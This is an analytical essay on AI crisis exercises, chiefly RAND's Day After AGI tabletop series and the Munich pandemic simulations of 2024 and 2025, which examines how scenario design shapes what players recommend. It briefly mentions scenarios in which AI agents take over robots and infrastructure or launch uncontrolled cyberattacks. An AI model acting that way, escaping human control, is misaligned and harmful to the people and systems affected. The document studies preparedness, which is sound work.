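# Crisis exercises and scenarios about AI-enabled biological threats and robot uprisings

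## How a crisis exercise about AI works

A crisis exercise presents officials, executives or experts with a fictional emergency and asks them what they would do. Armies have rehearsed wars this way for two centuries, and disaster agencies do the same for floods and earthquakes. More recently, research institutes, governments and companies have run exercises about artificial intelligence. Their scenarios include a pandemic that begins with an AI-designed virus, a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls, and a Chinese crash programme to build machines that match human intelligence. Nothing on that scale has happened, so planners have no past cases to learn from, and a rehearsal is an inexpensive way to find out what a government would lack in a real emergency.

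Much of the published material comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation that has long worked for the US military. O’Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* covers a pandemic exercise held in February 2025 by the Munich Security Conference and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats. FP Analytics, the research and advisory arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, also designs simulations for policymakers. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), citing Axios, reports that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers have been practising for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out banking or the internet.

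A large language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions, write software and explain a scientific paper. An AI agent is a large language model that is connected to other programs and can carry out a task step by step. A biological design tool is a narrower kind of AI, trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, that predicts how molecules will behave or proposes new ones.

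Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. Roughly, it means an AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can do. Some definitions emphasize how quickly such a system would surpass human ability. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that equals or beats people at most economically useful cognitive tasks. RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that AGI remained hypothetical and that the world did not fully agree on what it was. This disagreement affects what players recommend.

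### Tabletop exercises, wargames and written scenarios

In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles talk through a fictional emergency together. *Exercise Descriptions*, by the US disaster agency FEMA, describes two versions. In the basic one, the situation stays constant while the group works through a list of problems. In the more advanced one, the organisers give the group prewritten messages that change the situation. Nobody is trying to defeat the players. The exercise gives a better idea of who has authority to do what and where the plans have gaps.

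A wargame adds resistance to the players' plans. In the working definition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. Umpires or rules usually settle what each move achieves. The handbook traces the modern form to two Prussian officers, a father and son, who devised a set of rules for it in the 1820s.

An example from the handbook shows what the loop can produce. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months on a wargame about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days, using 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before the British could affect the outcome. The British then reworked their mobilisation plans. Grierson's players discovered the shortage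 of ships by trying to move an army while umpires kept track, and officers who only discussed the same war might never have noticed it.

In *Does it Matter if You Call it a Wargame?*, Pournelle, a former US Navy officer who designs wargames, thinks that the distinction between wargames and other exercises has practical consequences. He complains that sponsors hold an unstructured conversation, call it a wargame, and then claim to be better prepared. He names RAND among the organisations whose tabletop exercises sometimes include people speaking for the enemy, but notes that these people are a minority in the room and lack the enemy's freedom to act. He still values tabletop exercises for sorting out jurisdictions and procedures, but would not use one to calculate how a confrontation ends.

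Other specialists require less opposition than Pournelle does. Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* reproduces a definition by Perla, who wrote a standard history of wargaming. That definition requires players who represent opposing sides. His revised version, which the Naval Postgraduate School prints, drops the opposing sides but still requires that events affect the players' decisions and that those decisions affect what happens next.

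People ordinarily use "war game" and "tabletop exercise" interchangeably. In July 2026, members of the US Congress worked through simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure at an event hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The report by DiMolfetta (2026), *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, uses "war game" in its headline and "tabletop exercise" in its summary. RAND likewise calls its AI sessions both games and exercises, though they are tabletop exercises.

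A written scenario has no players, so its writers decide everything that happens, including how governments and companies respond. *AI 2027*, a widely read example, describes AI development over a few years and has two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful systems continues and one in which it slows. Its writers worked through the story one period at a time, then threw away the first version and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

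Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Rich Girven of RAND says the purpose of his organisation's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". An exercise can therefore be useful even if its designers think the crisis is unlikely, as long as the response is worth practising, but a scenario that aims at accuracy can't be justified that way.

### Two hours at RAND

RAND runs its Day After AGI exercises on its Infinite Potential platform. The exercises share one pattern, which the Two Moonshots scenario illustrates. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes this scenario after six runs.

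Each RAND exercise brings together ten to 16 people for two hours and requires no preparation. RAND kept the format simple so that it could repeat each scenario with many different groups. Players typically act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, although RAND asks some groups to speak from their own experience instead. Whoever plays the Treasury secretary, for example, represents the Treasury's interests and need not imitate anyone who has held the job. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, convenes the meeting and encourages the others to speak.

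The first turn, or stage, opens with a briefing from an expert. In Two Moonshots, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. The players ask questions about the facts and then discuss what the United States should try to achieve. They weigh several courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up and recommend a response to the president.

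The second turn brings another briefing, usually with worse or unexpected news. In this exercise, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and it wants direct government support. The group debates its options again. Before everyone leaves, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first-turn decisions in hindsight. Some groups also backcast, which means working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent it or soften its effects.

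RAND prepares the scenario for both turns before the players arrive. The premise of the exercise is whatever the designers fix in advance and the players have to accept. Part of it is the same in every session. RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology, world politics and the weak points in today's systems are much as they are now, apart from the changes the scenario introduces. Smith and colleagues say the interval is short because AI is developing quickly, which makes a near-term crisis more useful to explore. The interval is sometimes even shorter, as in the Robot Insurgency runs, which began in spring 2025 and set their crisis in late 2025 or early 2026.

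An advantage of leaving the world unchanged is that if the players lack a tool they need, the real government probably lacks it too. But this also rules out any defence that governments or companies might build in the meantime, and AI can change a lot in a year and a half. Whether that matters depends on the scenario. A driving assumption is one that would change an exercise's conclusion if it were changed, and much of what follows is a search for such assumptions.

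The players matter as well as the script. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited current and former officials from the defence, foreign affairs, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies, and sought a mix of people who knew AI well and people who did not. It filled the remaining places with analysts from its own staff, universities and think tanks. The published attendance figures for the four runs add up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had a single official among 12 players, so "participants concluded" can refer to the views of officials in one session and mostly those of analysts in another.

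### From conversation to after-action report

A dedicated notetaker takes notes throughout the session. RAND analysts who watched then use the notes from several runs of the same scenario to write an after-action report, the organisers' published account of what players discussed and concluded. They sort the material under three headings. A *key issue* is a judgement on which the players' recommendations depended. A *capability* is something players wished the government had. A *playbook* is a response plan that somebody should write before a crisis.

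Two Moonshots shows how an entry gets onto such a list. When the American company announced its breakthrough, players had to decide whether to believe its technical claims, which was a key issue. This led them to want the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. They also wanted a framework for dealings between the government and AI companies, with terms set in advance.

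Predd and colleagues found that players who had all heard the same briefing made different recommendations depending on how much time they thought the country had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who expected AGI to give a decisive advantage to whoever developed it first favoured an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage over China in exchange for an understanding with it.

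The sorting requires some interpretation. Smith and colleagues say that notetakers record both what players explicitly ask for and what the discussion implies would be useful. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its response options between runs to sharpen the discussion. An after-action report is therefore more like a comparison of careful minutes from several meetings than the results of an experiment.

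### From nuclear weapons to AI

The name and much of the method come from a study of nuclear weapons. After the Cold War, the US Air Force wanted to know what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean for American strategy. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) presented four fictional crises to teams of six to 12 people, who acted as advisers to the president. The crises concerned the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on Korea and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. In all, 239 people took part in at least one exercise.

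Each exercise had three steps. On "the day of", the advisers faced a critical change in the nuclear situation. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The exercise then went back months or years to "the day before", and the advisers considered which policies might have made the crisis less likely or less damaging. They wrote a memo for the president at every step. RAND's AI exercises have shortened this to two turns, though some groups still do a version of "the day before" at the end, called backcasting.

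Millot and colleagues explained why they rejected other methods. A literature review would have captured only the views of people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They decided against a questionnaire because they could not draw a random sample of Washington's policy staff, the answers would depend on the wording of the questions, and percentages would make the results look more precise than they were. They also considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another the new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might take a different course, which would have prevented them from comparing what different groups proposed, and because running the games would have kept them too busy to watch the players.

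The AI exercises involve the same trade-off. Every group receives the same second turn, so RAND can compare the notes from ten sessions, but players never find out whether their first decision would have worked. In 1993 the researchers claimed no statistical relevance for their findings. They said only that they believed they had identified the main schools of thought in Washington.

RAND soon used the format for a subject much nearer to AI. In 1995 the Pentagon wanted help thinking about attacks on computer networks, then a new worry. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995, revising it along the way. In the scenario, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and the fighting spread to information systems in the United States. According to the report, the method was well suited to a subject that was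 new, technically complex and unfamiliar to most policymakers, because it gave officials a quick education as well as a chance to argue about policy. AI fits that description at least as well, so players in an AI exercise are often giving opinions on something they have only just learned about.

### Why rehearse a crisis at all

RAND focused on crises rather than on drafting laws because of a view about how AI policy will develop. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI could be very large, but that nobody can say what form they will take, so the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through rules made in advance. They expect policy to develop as the government responds to particular incidents. If that is right, the useful preparation is to work out beforehand what information and resources officials will need. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes the more general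 point that the tools and plans for a crisis must be in place long before it begins.

I would call this a forecast about politics whether it came from a pundit or a research institute.

The exercises assume that countries will not legislate before a crisis. They cannot test this forecast because every session begins with the crisis already under way, and for the same reason they are better at revealing gaps in emergency response than at comparing response with prevention. Rehearsal would still be useful if the forecast is wrong, since a country that legislated early would also benefit from an emergency plan.

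### The size of the series

RAND set up its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. RAND funded the Robot Insurgency work from its operating income and from gifts, including some made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 700 attendances, or 13 to 14 people per run, which fits the stated group size. RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later, less exact total of "hundreds" of simulations.

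Three published reports cover far fewer runs, 20 in total. The Two Moonshots report, the first of the series, appeared on 14 October 2025 and covers six runs. Smith and colleagues followed on 22 October with a report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents take over robots and infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), published on 6 April 2026, covers ten runs of the pandemic exercise with 119 participants.

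RAND also uses formats other than the imitation cabinet meeting. In a scenario listed by Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), the players play leaders of companies and civil society groups. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used observations from five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review to ask what such organisations could do about AI risks that governments are unlikely to manage in time.

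## How the pandemic scenarios are built

Organisers have published accounts of three exercises in which AI helps to cause a pandemic. The first two took place in Munich, one in February 2024 and the other a year later. The third is Viral Uplift, which RAND ran ten times before reporting on it in April 2026. In each scenario, somebody uses AI to make a new virus, which spreads around the world. The designers made different choices about most other details, including who releases the virus, how much AI helps the attackers, when the players find out, and how much AI helps to end the pandemic. Those choices shaped much of what the players argued about.

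### Munich, February 2024

FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024) describes a simulation for 24 senior people from the security, health and technology sectors. They met alongside the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political and military leaders. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, supported the project.

In Munich, players worked in pairs and represented countries and institutions with different interests, whereas RAND's players usually all advise one president. The countries were Brazil, China, India, Kenya, South Africa and the United States. The institutions included the European Union, the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank, the UN's disarmament office and the Africa Centres for Disease Control (Africa CDC). Two more teams represented fictional coalitions, one of health and drug companies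 and one for the responsible use of AI. No team on the published list played the attackers.

The story begins in December 2025, 22 months after the session. News media report a new respiratory illness in Asia. Some scientists notice unexpected mutations and suggest somebody may have engineered the virus, but nobody has proof. Within weeks the virus reaches Europe and Africa and overwhelms hospitals. It kills a fifth of the people it infects, and protective equipment and test supplies run short. A fictional charity, the Global Vaccine Library Consortium, uses AI to speed up the design, testing and manufacture of a vaccine. False claims that AI is dangerous and untrustworthy then spread on social media. They are most popular in countries that fared badly in the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines.

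The players mostly treated this as a health emergency. The Africa CDC team said it had no respirators, the Indian team said it had too little vaccine, and both looked to regional manufacturers for help. China's team emphasised how much the country had invested in vaccines and complained that others had distrusted them without good reason during COVID-19. When teams called for more doses in poorer countries, the drug companies' team answered that worldwide distribution was complicated and that governments would have to work with industry early. The WHO and AI coalition teams worked together to publish reliable information about the vaccine.

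The second move is set in July 2026. A safe and effective vaccine now exists, more people are getting it, and the pandemic is slowing. An anarchist terror group then claims responsibility for the virus. Intelligence agencies conclude that the group recruited disgruntled scientists, stole equipment and materials from a high-security laboratory, and used AI tools to design and produce the virus. The WHO calls an international summit on biosecurity.

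At this point, several players, including China's team, began to treat the virus as a weapon of mass destruction and turned to the UN's disarmament office. The office's team started the UN procedure for investigating the alleged use of biological weapons, but warned that attribution would be difficult because the attackers had worked and bought supplies in several countries. The US and EU teams asked for stricter laboratory security. Other players complained that a few uncooperative states could paralyse the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans such weapons. The Africa CDC team said that poorer countries were suffering from the virus although they had developed neither it nor the technology used to make it.

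FP Analytics attributed the change to the news about where the virus came from. That is plausible, but the same briefing also told the players that the vaccine worked, that the emergency was easing and that a biosecurity summit was about to meet. The players may have had more time to discuss treaties because they no longer had to find respirators. With only one session, nobody can tell how much each piece of news contributed. Another exercise could test this by identifying the terrorists while the outbreak is still growing and the vaccine is unfinished, which is close to what NTI did the following year.

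### Munich, February 2025

NTI and the Munich Security Conference had run four exercises together before this one, according to NTI's *Report Launch*. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, NTI's account of the session by Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, lists everyone who took part. Ernest Moniz, the head of NTI, and Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German ambassador, chaired the session, which had 14 other participants.

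The foreword describes a group of senior leaders from government, industry, academia and think tanks, but the participant list shows only one of the 14 with a job in a government or its armed forces, a colonel who directs the German military's microbiology institute. The rest include professors, company executives and fellows of think tanks, some of them former officials. Two came from organisations in Beijing. One was a former president of NTI, and another chaired CEPI, the sponsor of the 2024 simulation. Two worked for Twist Bioscience, a company that sells synthetic DNA. This is relevant because the report later says that several participants held up the DNA synthesis industry as a good example of self-regulation. The two Twist employees' jobs don't make that view wrong, and they probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the room.

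The first move takes place on 15 July 2026, 17 months after the session. An outbreak begins in the fictional country of Ankovia, where cases appear in several cities at once. This pattern is suspicious, and early research also finds signs of genetic engineering. Twelve other countries soon report cases. No vaccine or treatment works, and one infection in ten leads to paralysis and respiratory failure, so ventilators become scarce.

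The second move is set four weeks later. The WHO has declared a pandemic emergency, and the authorities have identified the attackers as KILL-9, a well-funded Ankovian extremist group whose members include microbiologists and virologists. They are so dissatisfied with their country that they want a catastrophe, which they expect to survive on a well-stocked rural compound. They had posed as a biotechnology start-up. Investigators who search the compound confirm that the group used biological design tools. Scientists elsewhere are using AI to work on a vaccine.

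The third move takes place a year later. More than 60 million people have died, and vaccination is only just beginning. The players now sit on an international commission that is investigating the origins of the virus and must recommend how to prevent the misuse of AI in biology. NTI gives them six courses of action, ranging from restrictions on the data that developers use to train biological models to codes of conduct for scientists. They consider how well each one would work, whether it is feasible and how much useful science it would hold back, then recommend adopting it, rejecting it or exploring it further.

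The commission's task probably shaped the results as much as anything in the plot. All six options concern AI tools, the data behind them, or the people who build and use them. A commission asked to reduce deaths in the next pandemic might have spent its time on ventilators, masks and vaccine factories, as the 2024 players did in their first move. NTI had also chosen the subjects for the earlier moves. In July 2026, as the fictional outbreak spread, the players discussed what a biological design tool is, how the attackers might have used one and why so few safeguards existed.

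They didn't stay entirely within those limits. Some suggested watching supply chains and financial transactions for signs of a weapons project, for example. But the six published findings are about the risks, benefits and control of AI in biology, and none is about treating the sick. The findings match what NTI set out to study, but a reader can't use them to decide whether a government should spend its next million on controlling AI tools or on respirators.

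### RAND's Viral Uplift

The RAND scenario that Shenk and colleagues describe begins when somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a global pandemic. At the same time, several states and nonstate groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. About 12 senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts played in each session.

The players' recommendations depended on whether they judged AI to be a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. They also depended on whether players chose to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors, where they thought the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie, and how they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress.

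"Force multiplier" is a military term for something that makes an existing force more effective, as night-vision goggles do for infantry. If AI is a force multiplier for biological weapons, it makes already dangerous laboratories and groups more dangerous, but the list of suspects stays much the same. If it is a game changer, there may be many more suspects, or attackers may be able to make things that nobody could make before.

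This judgement could affect the choice between restricting models and pursuing particular actors. An intelligence agency can watch a few dozen known programmes and groups, but not everyone with a computer and a motive, so an official who expects thousands of new suspects has a stronger reason to restrict the models. An official who expects the threat to come from known programmes and groups may see such restrictions as a burden on researchers with little benefit to security.

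RAND can compare the answers of ten groups that faced the same crisis, while the reports on the two Munich exercises each cover a single session. But the comparison shows only that people disagree about whether AI is a game changer. More sessions would not settle whether it is, because that is a question of fact.

Severance and colleagues also call the misuse of AI for biological weapons a force multiplier, but they add that traditional security frameworks are not ready to prevent it or deal with it. In RAND's sessions, "force multiplier" stood for the less drastic of two positions, so the shared term does not show that the two groups agree.

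RAND's players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help with any outbreak, including a natural one. They also wanted to monitor and analyse the spread of biological weapons, and they wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Players in NTI's commission received a list of ways to control AI in biology and ranked them, whereas RAND's players had to decide, among other things, whether to control the models or pursue particular actors.

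### Terrorists or an accident

In both Munich exercises, a small group with scientific skills releases the virus on purpose, and threats of retaliation would do little to deter the group. KILL-9 wants most people to suffer and believes that its own members will be safe. A government facing such a group has to find it early or keep it from getting the means to attack. Discussions that start from KILL-9 therefore tend towards checks on tools, materials and customers.

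States differ in that they have cities and economies to lose, and they usually want something that another state can give or refuse. RAND's designers put several states into a race for biological weapons, so players had reason to ask what a rival would have to do before the United States responded, and what threat might stop the rival from going that far. This is presumably why thresholds for escalation and deterrence became a key issue in Viral Uplift. They are not among NTI's six findings.

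The choice also affects what happens after the first outbreak. In the 2024 and 2025 stories, the authorities learn who made the virus, and the players turn to preventing a future case. In RAND's scenario, other programmes are under way during the pandemic, and any of them might produce a second virus. This gives players an urgent reason to want monitoring of who is acquiring what, and may help explain why they asked for it.

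Smaller details, such as whether an outbreak begins with a theft, a purchase or an accident, can also influence the order in which players think of safeguards, all of which may be sensible. In the 2024 scenario, the attackers stole what they needed from a high-security laboratory, and two of the teams went on to ask for better laboratory security. KILL-9 posed as a legitimate company, so the 2025 scenario tests how well suppliers know their customers. An accident draws attention to the safety practices of whoever was handling the virus.

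Participants in 2025 compared KILL-9 to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to develop biological weapons, and to al-Qaeda's similar programme. According to Severance and colleagues, such groups failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because police and intelligence agencies caught them in time. NTI's designers removed both obstacles by giving KILL-9 its own virologists and keeping its compound hidden until the virus is already spreading. The historical cases are good evidence that some groups want biological weapons, but much weaker evidence that one would succeed, which the scenario also assumes.

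### What AI adds to the attack

KILL-9's expertise makes it unclear what the scenario is meant to illustrate. Severance and colleagues distinguish two effects of AI. It could lower the barriers, so that less skilled people can attempt an attack, and raise the ceiling, so that skilled people can do more harm. A well-funded team of virologists using AI to make a worse virus fits the second effect, but much of the discussion in Munich was about the first.

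The players broadly agreed that for now only technically sophisticated people could use design tools to create or alter a pathogen like the one in the story. They expected this to change as developers combine design tools with large language models and automated laboratories. Some imagined a user giving a goal to a language model, which then directs the other tools and the laboratory robots with hardly any human involvement. This forecast deserves attention because informed people made it, but the events in Ankovia are not evidence for or against it.

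Participants disagreed about how much AI could help an attacker. Some thought it might greatly reduce the expertise an attacker needs for planning and design. Others answered that AI can't remove many of the remaining obstacles, such as the need for specialised materials, equipment and facilities. Several participants added that AI may guide someone through a complex protocol without supplying tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work.

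This objection only slightly weakens the KILL-9 scenario, because the designers gave the group money, trained staff and a respectable front. It applies to the next step in the argument, which moves from a group like KILL-9 to a much larger number of people who have none of those things.

The players of 2024 had a similar reservation. After the second move, they left their roles and discussed what the simulation meant for the real world. One of the main conclusions was that AI alone cannot produce a pathogen, because somebody still has to turn digital information into a physical product, so the players called the screening of DNA orders urgent. That call clearly came from them, but FP Analytics combined their reflections with its own research, and it isn't always possible to tell whether other points came from the 24 leaders who played or from the analysts who wrote up the session.

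Severance and colleagues also record a disagreement about how much AI would help states develop biological weapons. One participant argued that governments usually have the expertise already and so have less need of AI. Others replied that AI would still make weapons more effective for any state that chose to use it. They saw no feasible way to prevent this except by influencing what states want, because the same technology has so many peaceful uses.

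This exchange bears on RAND's premise that states and other groups race for AI-enabled weapons. If the lone dissenter is right, AI would help the best-equipped competitors least, so it is less clear why they would race for it. The replies suggest that a government with capable scientists may still want a more effective weapon. A government might also start its own programme out of fear that a rival has found a game changer, even if the rival has not. The race RAND describes could therefore happen even if the dissenter is right about the technology, as long as enough governments believe otherwise.

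Another participant suggested that AI may help nonstate groups mainly with attack and states mainly with defence. A small group would gain expertise it lacked, while a state that could already have built a weapon would gain more from faster detection, quicker analysis of a new pathogen and earlier vaccines. On this view, the number of possible attackers grows while governments get better at stopping outbreaks. Whether the public ends up safer depends on which happens faster, and the designers of the three exercises had to make some assumption about this before play began.

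The 2025 exercise can't show that existing and emerging AI tools offer technically feasible ways to engineer pandemic pathogens, because NTI's designers decided in advance that the tools worked. Severance and colleagues nonetheless report that participants thought it had demonstrated this. The exercise did show that 14 well-informed people considered the scenario a realistic threat, but they already held that view when they arrived in Munich.

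### When the players learn the cause

Players in both Munich exercises suspected early that somebody had engineered the virus. Throughout the first move of the 2024 exercise, some scientists suggested this without confirmation, and the teams stayed focused on vaccines and respirators. Confirmation came seven months later, when the worst of the pandemic was over. In the 2025 exercise, the authorities named the culprits four weeks after the first briefing, a year before any vaccine would be available.

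Players who learn late in an exercise that the outbreak was deliberate get practice at running a health emergency without knowing whether they are under attack, as real officials would probably have to. Learning early gives them more time to discuss the attackers and their tools, but they skip the period when every decision has to allow for several possible causes. In that period, a government might have to decide whether to share samples with a country it half suspects, or whether to close a laboratory that may have nothing to do with the outbreak.

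Both sets of designers also made attribution easier than it might be in reality. In the 2024 scenario, the terrorists announced what they had done, and intelligence agencies filled in the details. KILL-9 left evidence on its compound. The FBI took almost seven years to name the man it held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, in a case confined to one country. The UN disarmament team in the 2024 exercise warned that attribution would be difficult, even though the briefing had just identified those responsible.

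NTI's scenario quickly establishes that the attackers used design tools, which leaves its commission of inquiry free to discuss how to govern AI. If the investigation were still open in August 2027, the commission would have to spend its time on that instead. But this means players never have to choose safeguards without knowing whether AI played any part. They recommend controls on design tools after learning for certain that attackers used them, while a real commission might have to make the same recommendation on much weaker evidence, over the objections of companies and scientists who deny that their tools were involved.

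### Whether AI also helps with the vaccine

In the 2024 story, the fictional consortium used AI to speed up the vaccine from design to deployment, and within about seven months vaccination was bringing the outbreak under control. The vaccine's success gave the AI coalition's team a strong argument in the second move. The team conceded that terrorists had used AI to make the virus but pointed out that AI had also been crucial to saving lives. It accepted that the technology industry had a duty to regulate itself and warned that punitive rules could stifle the next life-saving invention.

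The plot also resembles the programme of the exercise's sponsor, CEPI, which helps to lead the 100 Days Mission, a campaign to have vaccines and other countermeasures ready within 100 days of a new threat appearing. A 100-day timetable came up during the first move. FP Analytics concluded afterwards that the mission can't succeed without AI, and recommended shared platforms such as a vaccine library, which is roughly what the fictional consortium was. FP Analytics says it kept control of the research direction and the findings, and it is normal for a vaccine organisation to support an exercise about vaccines. But the designers wrote the library's success into the second briefing, so the exercise doesn't show that an AI-assisted vaccine library would work.

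NTI's designers gave the defenders much less. AI speeds up the vaccine in their scenario too, but the first doses arrive 400 days into the outbreak. That is slower than during COVID-19, when vaccine developers had little help from AI. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The 400-day wait also seems inconsistent with another part of the report, where Severance and colleagues write that AI could cut the development of vaccines and treatments from months to days or weeks.

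The vaccine could be slow because trials and the production of billions of doses take time, however quickly a computer designs it, and because some diseases are harder to vaccinate against than others. Even so, the assumptions favour the attackers, who get a working virus from their AI tools, while the defenders, who also have AI tools, take longer to produce a vaccine than in 2020. The delay is important to the plot because the commission in the third move meets after more than a year of uncontrolled spread.

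The 2025 players defended AI's benefits anyway. They insisted that safeguards should not hold back research on vaccines and disease surveillance, and worried that strict rules would leave scientists in poorer countries without access to the tools. NTI had asked them to consider how each option could hinder science, so the subject was bound to come up. They may also have been thinking of the real vaccines they expect AI to deliver, which would be better than the one in the script.

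## How the simulated death toll is calculated

The late arrival of the vaccine in NTI's scenario is also a major reason its disaster is so large. By the start of the third move, on 14 August 2027, the fictional virus has infected 856,763,136 people and killed 60,206,021. Ryan Ritterson and Audrey Cerles of the consulting firm Deloitte built the epidemic model that produced these figures. Severance and colleagues describe the model's structure and inputs in an appendix, in enough detail for a reader with a calculator to work out which inputs make the toll so large.

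### How the model works

Ritterson and Cerles used a compartmental model, a standard tool for studying epidemics. It divides a population into groups, called compartments, and uses equations to move people between them over time. Almost everybody starts out susceptible. People who catch the virus spend an average of four days in the exposed compartment and then ten days in the infectious one. Nine in ten recover, and the rest become paralysed and need a ventilator. Patients who get one stay on it for 28 days, and 95% of them survive. Those who don't get one all die. The compartment for vaccinated people stays empty for the first 400 days. The modellers ran the equations separately for each of the WHO's six world regions.

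The speed of the epidemic depends mainly on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. NTI's virus starts at 2.4, so ten people infect 24, who then infect about 58. If the number drops below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the one before and the outbreak dies out.

A "case" in this model is anyone who has ever caught the virus, including people with no symptoms. Real health ministries mostly count people who test positive, so they would have reported far fewer than 857 million cases, and deaths would have been a larger share of reported cases.

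### Which inputs come from data

Severance and colleagues cite published research for some inputs and write "Scenario" beside others, which means the designers chose those values for the story.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number at the start | 2.4 | Outbreaks of a related virus in 2022 |
| Effect of distancing and masks from day 30 | 40% less spread | COVID-19 studies |
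| Contagious period | 10 days | Data and clinical guidelines for the related virus |
| Time on a ventilator | 28 days | A small study of children |
| Infections that become severe | 10% | Scenario |
| Severe patients who seek treatment in time | 90% | Scenario |
| First vaccinations | Day 400 | Scenario |
| Vaccinations worldwide | 4 million a day | Scenario |
| Protection from one dose | 100% | Scenario |

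The figure of 2.4 is sourced but still uncertain. It is based on *Inferring enterovirus D68 transmission dynamics from the genomic data* (Grunnill, Eshaghi and colleagues, 2024), which covers two North American outbreaks. Severance and colleagues report a range of 2.1 to 2.7 for the peak of those outbreaks and use the midpoint. Such choices can become controversial, as the transmission rate did in Dark Winter, an American smallpox exercise from 2001. In NTI's case, though, the choices further down the table probably matter more.

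### Why distancing doesn't stop the virus

On day 30, people in the model start keeping their distance and wearing masks, which cuts the spread by 40% and lowers the reproduction number from 2.4 to 1.44. Ten people then infect about 14 others, so the epidemic still grows, but more slowly. Stopping it would have taken a cut of about 58%, which would bring the reproduction number down to about 1. Across the range of reproduction numbers from the 2022 outbreaks, the necessary cut runs from 52% to 63%, so the assumed 40% would not be enough in any case.

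The briefings show the effect of precautions. Cases rose from 54,712 to 363,333 in the four weeks between the first two moves, doubling about every ten days. Over the following year they doubled about every 33 days on average. If day 400 is the date of the third move, day 30 was 9 August 2026, three days before the second move, so nearly all of the fast growth happened before anyone took precautions. Later, immunity among people who had recovered would also have slowed the virus a little.

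In early 2020, real restrictions achieved more than this, at least for a time. According to *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, which uses data from 170 countries, the reproduction number in most countries fell below 1 only after governments introduced major restrictions. NTI's virus is much deadlier than COVID-19, so frightened people might well stay at home before anyone ordered them to.

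However, the modellers needed a figure that would hold for more than a year in every region, including places where most people cannot work from home. Most people with the fictional virus have mild symptoms or none, so they wouldn't know to isolate. A 40% cut is a defensible average under those conditions, but the result is very sensitive to this figure. A rough calculation from the model's published rates suggests that a 50% cut would have about doubled the time that cases took to double, which would have prevented most of the infections over a year.

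### When the ventilators run out

The 60.2 million deaths are 7% of the 856.8 million cases. The share was 1.5% at the first move and 2.7% at the second. It rises partly because the model counts people as cases on the day they catch the virus, whereas deaths happen later. On the last day, many recently infected people have not yet recovered or died, so 7% is not the final death rate.

The other reason is the shortage of ventilators. If nobody could get one, every severe case would be fatal and 10% of infected people would die. If everyone who sought treatment got one, about 1.5% would die. Ventilators greatly improve a patient's chance of survival, but because there are so few, they have much less effect on the total death toll.

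The six regions have about 658,000 ventilators in total. If each treated around 14 patients in succession over 400 days, together they could treat some nine million people. Ten per cent of all cases is about 86 million people. The nine million figure is itself too high, because most of the ventilators would be unused in the early months, when few people were ill. They are also unevenly distributed. The WHO's South-East Asian region has 26% of the population in the model but 8% of the ventilators.

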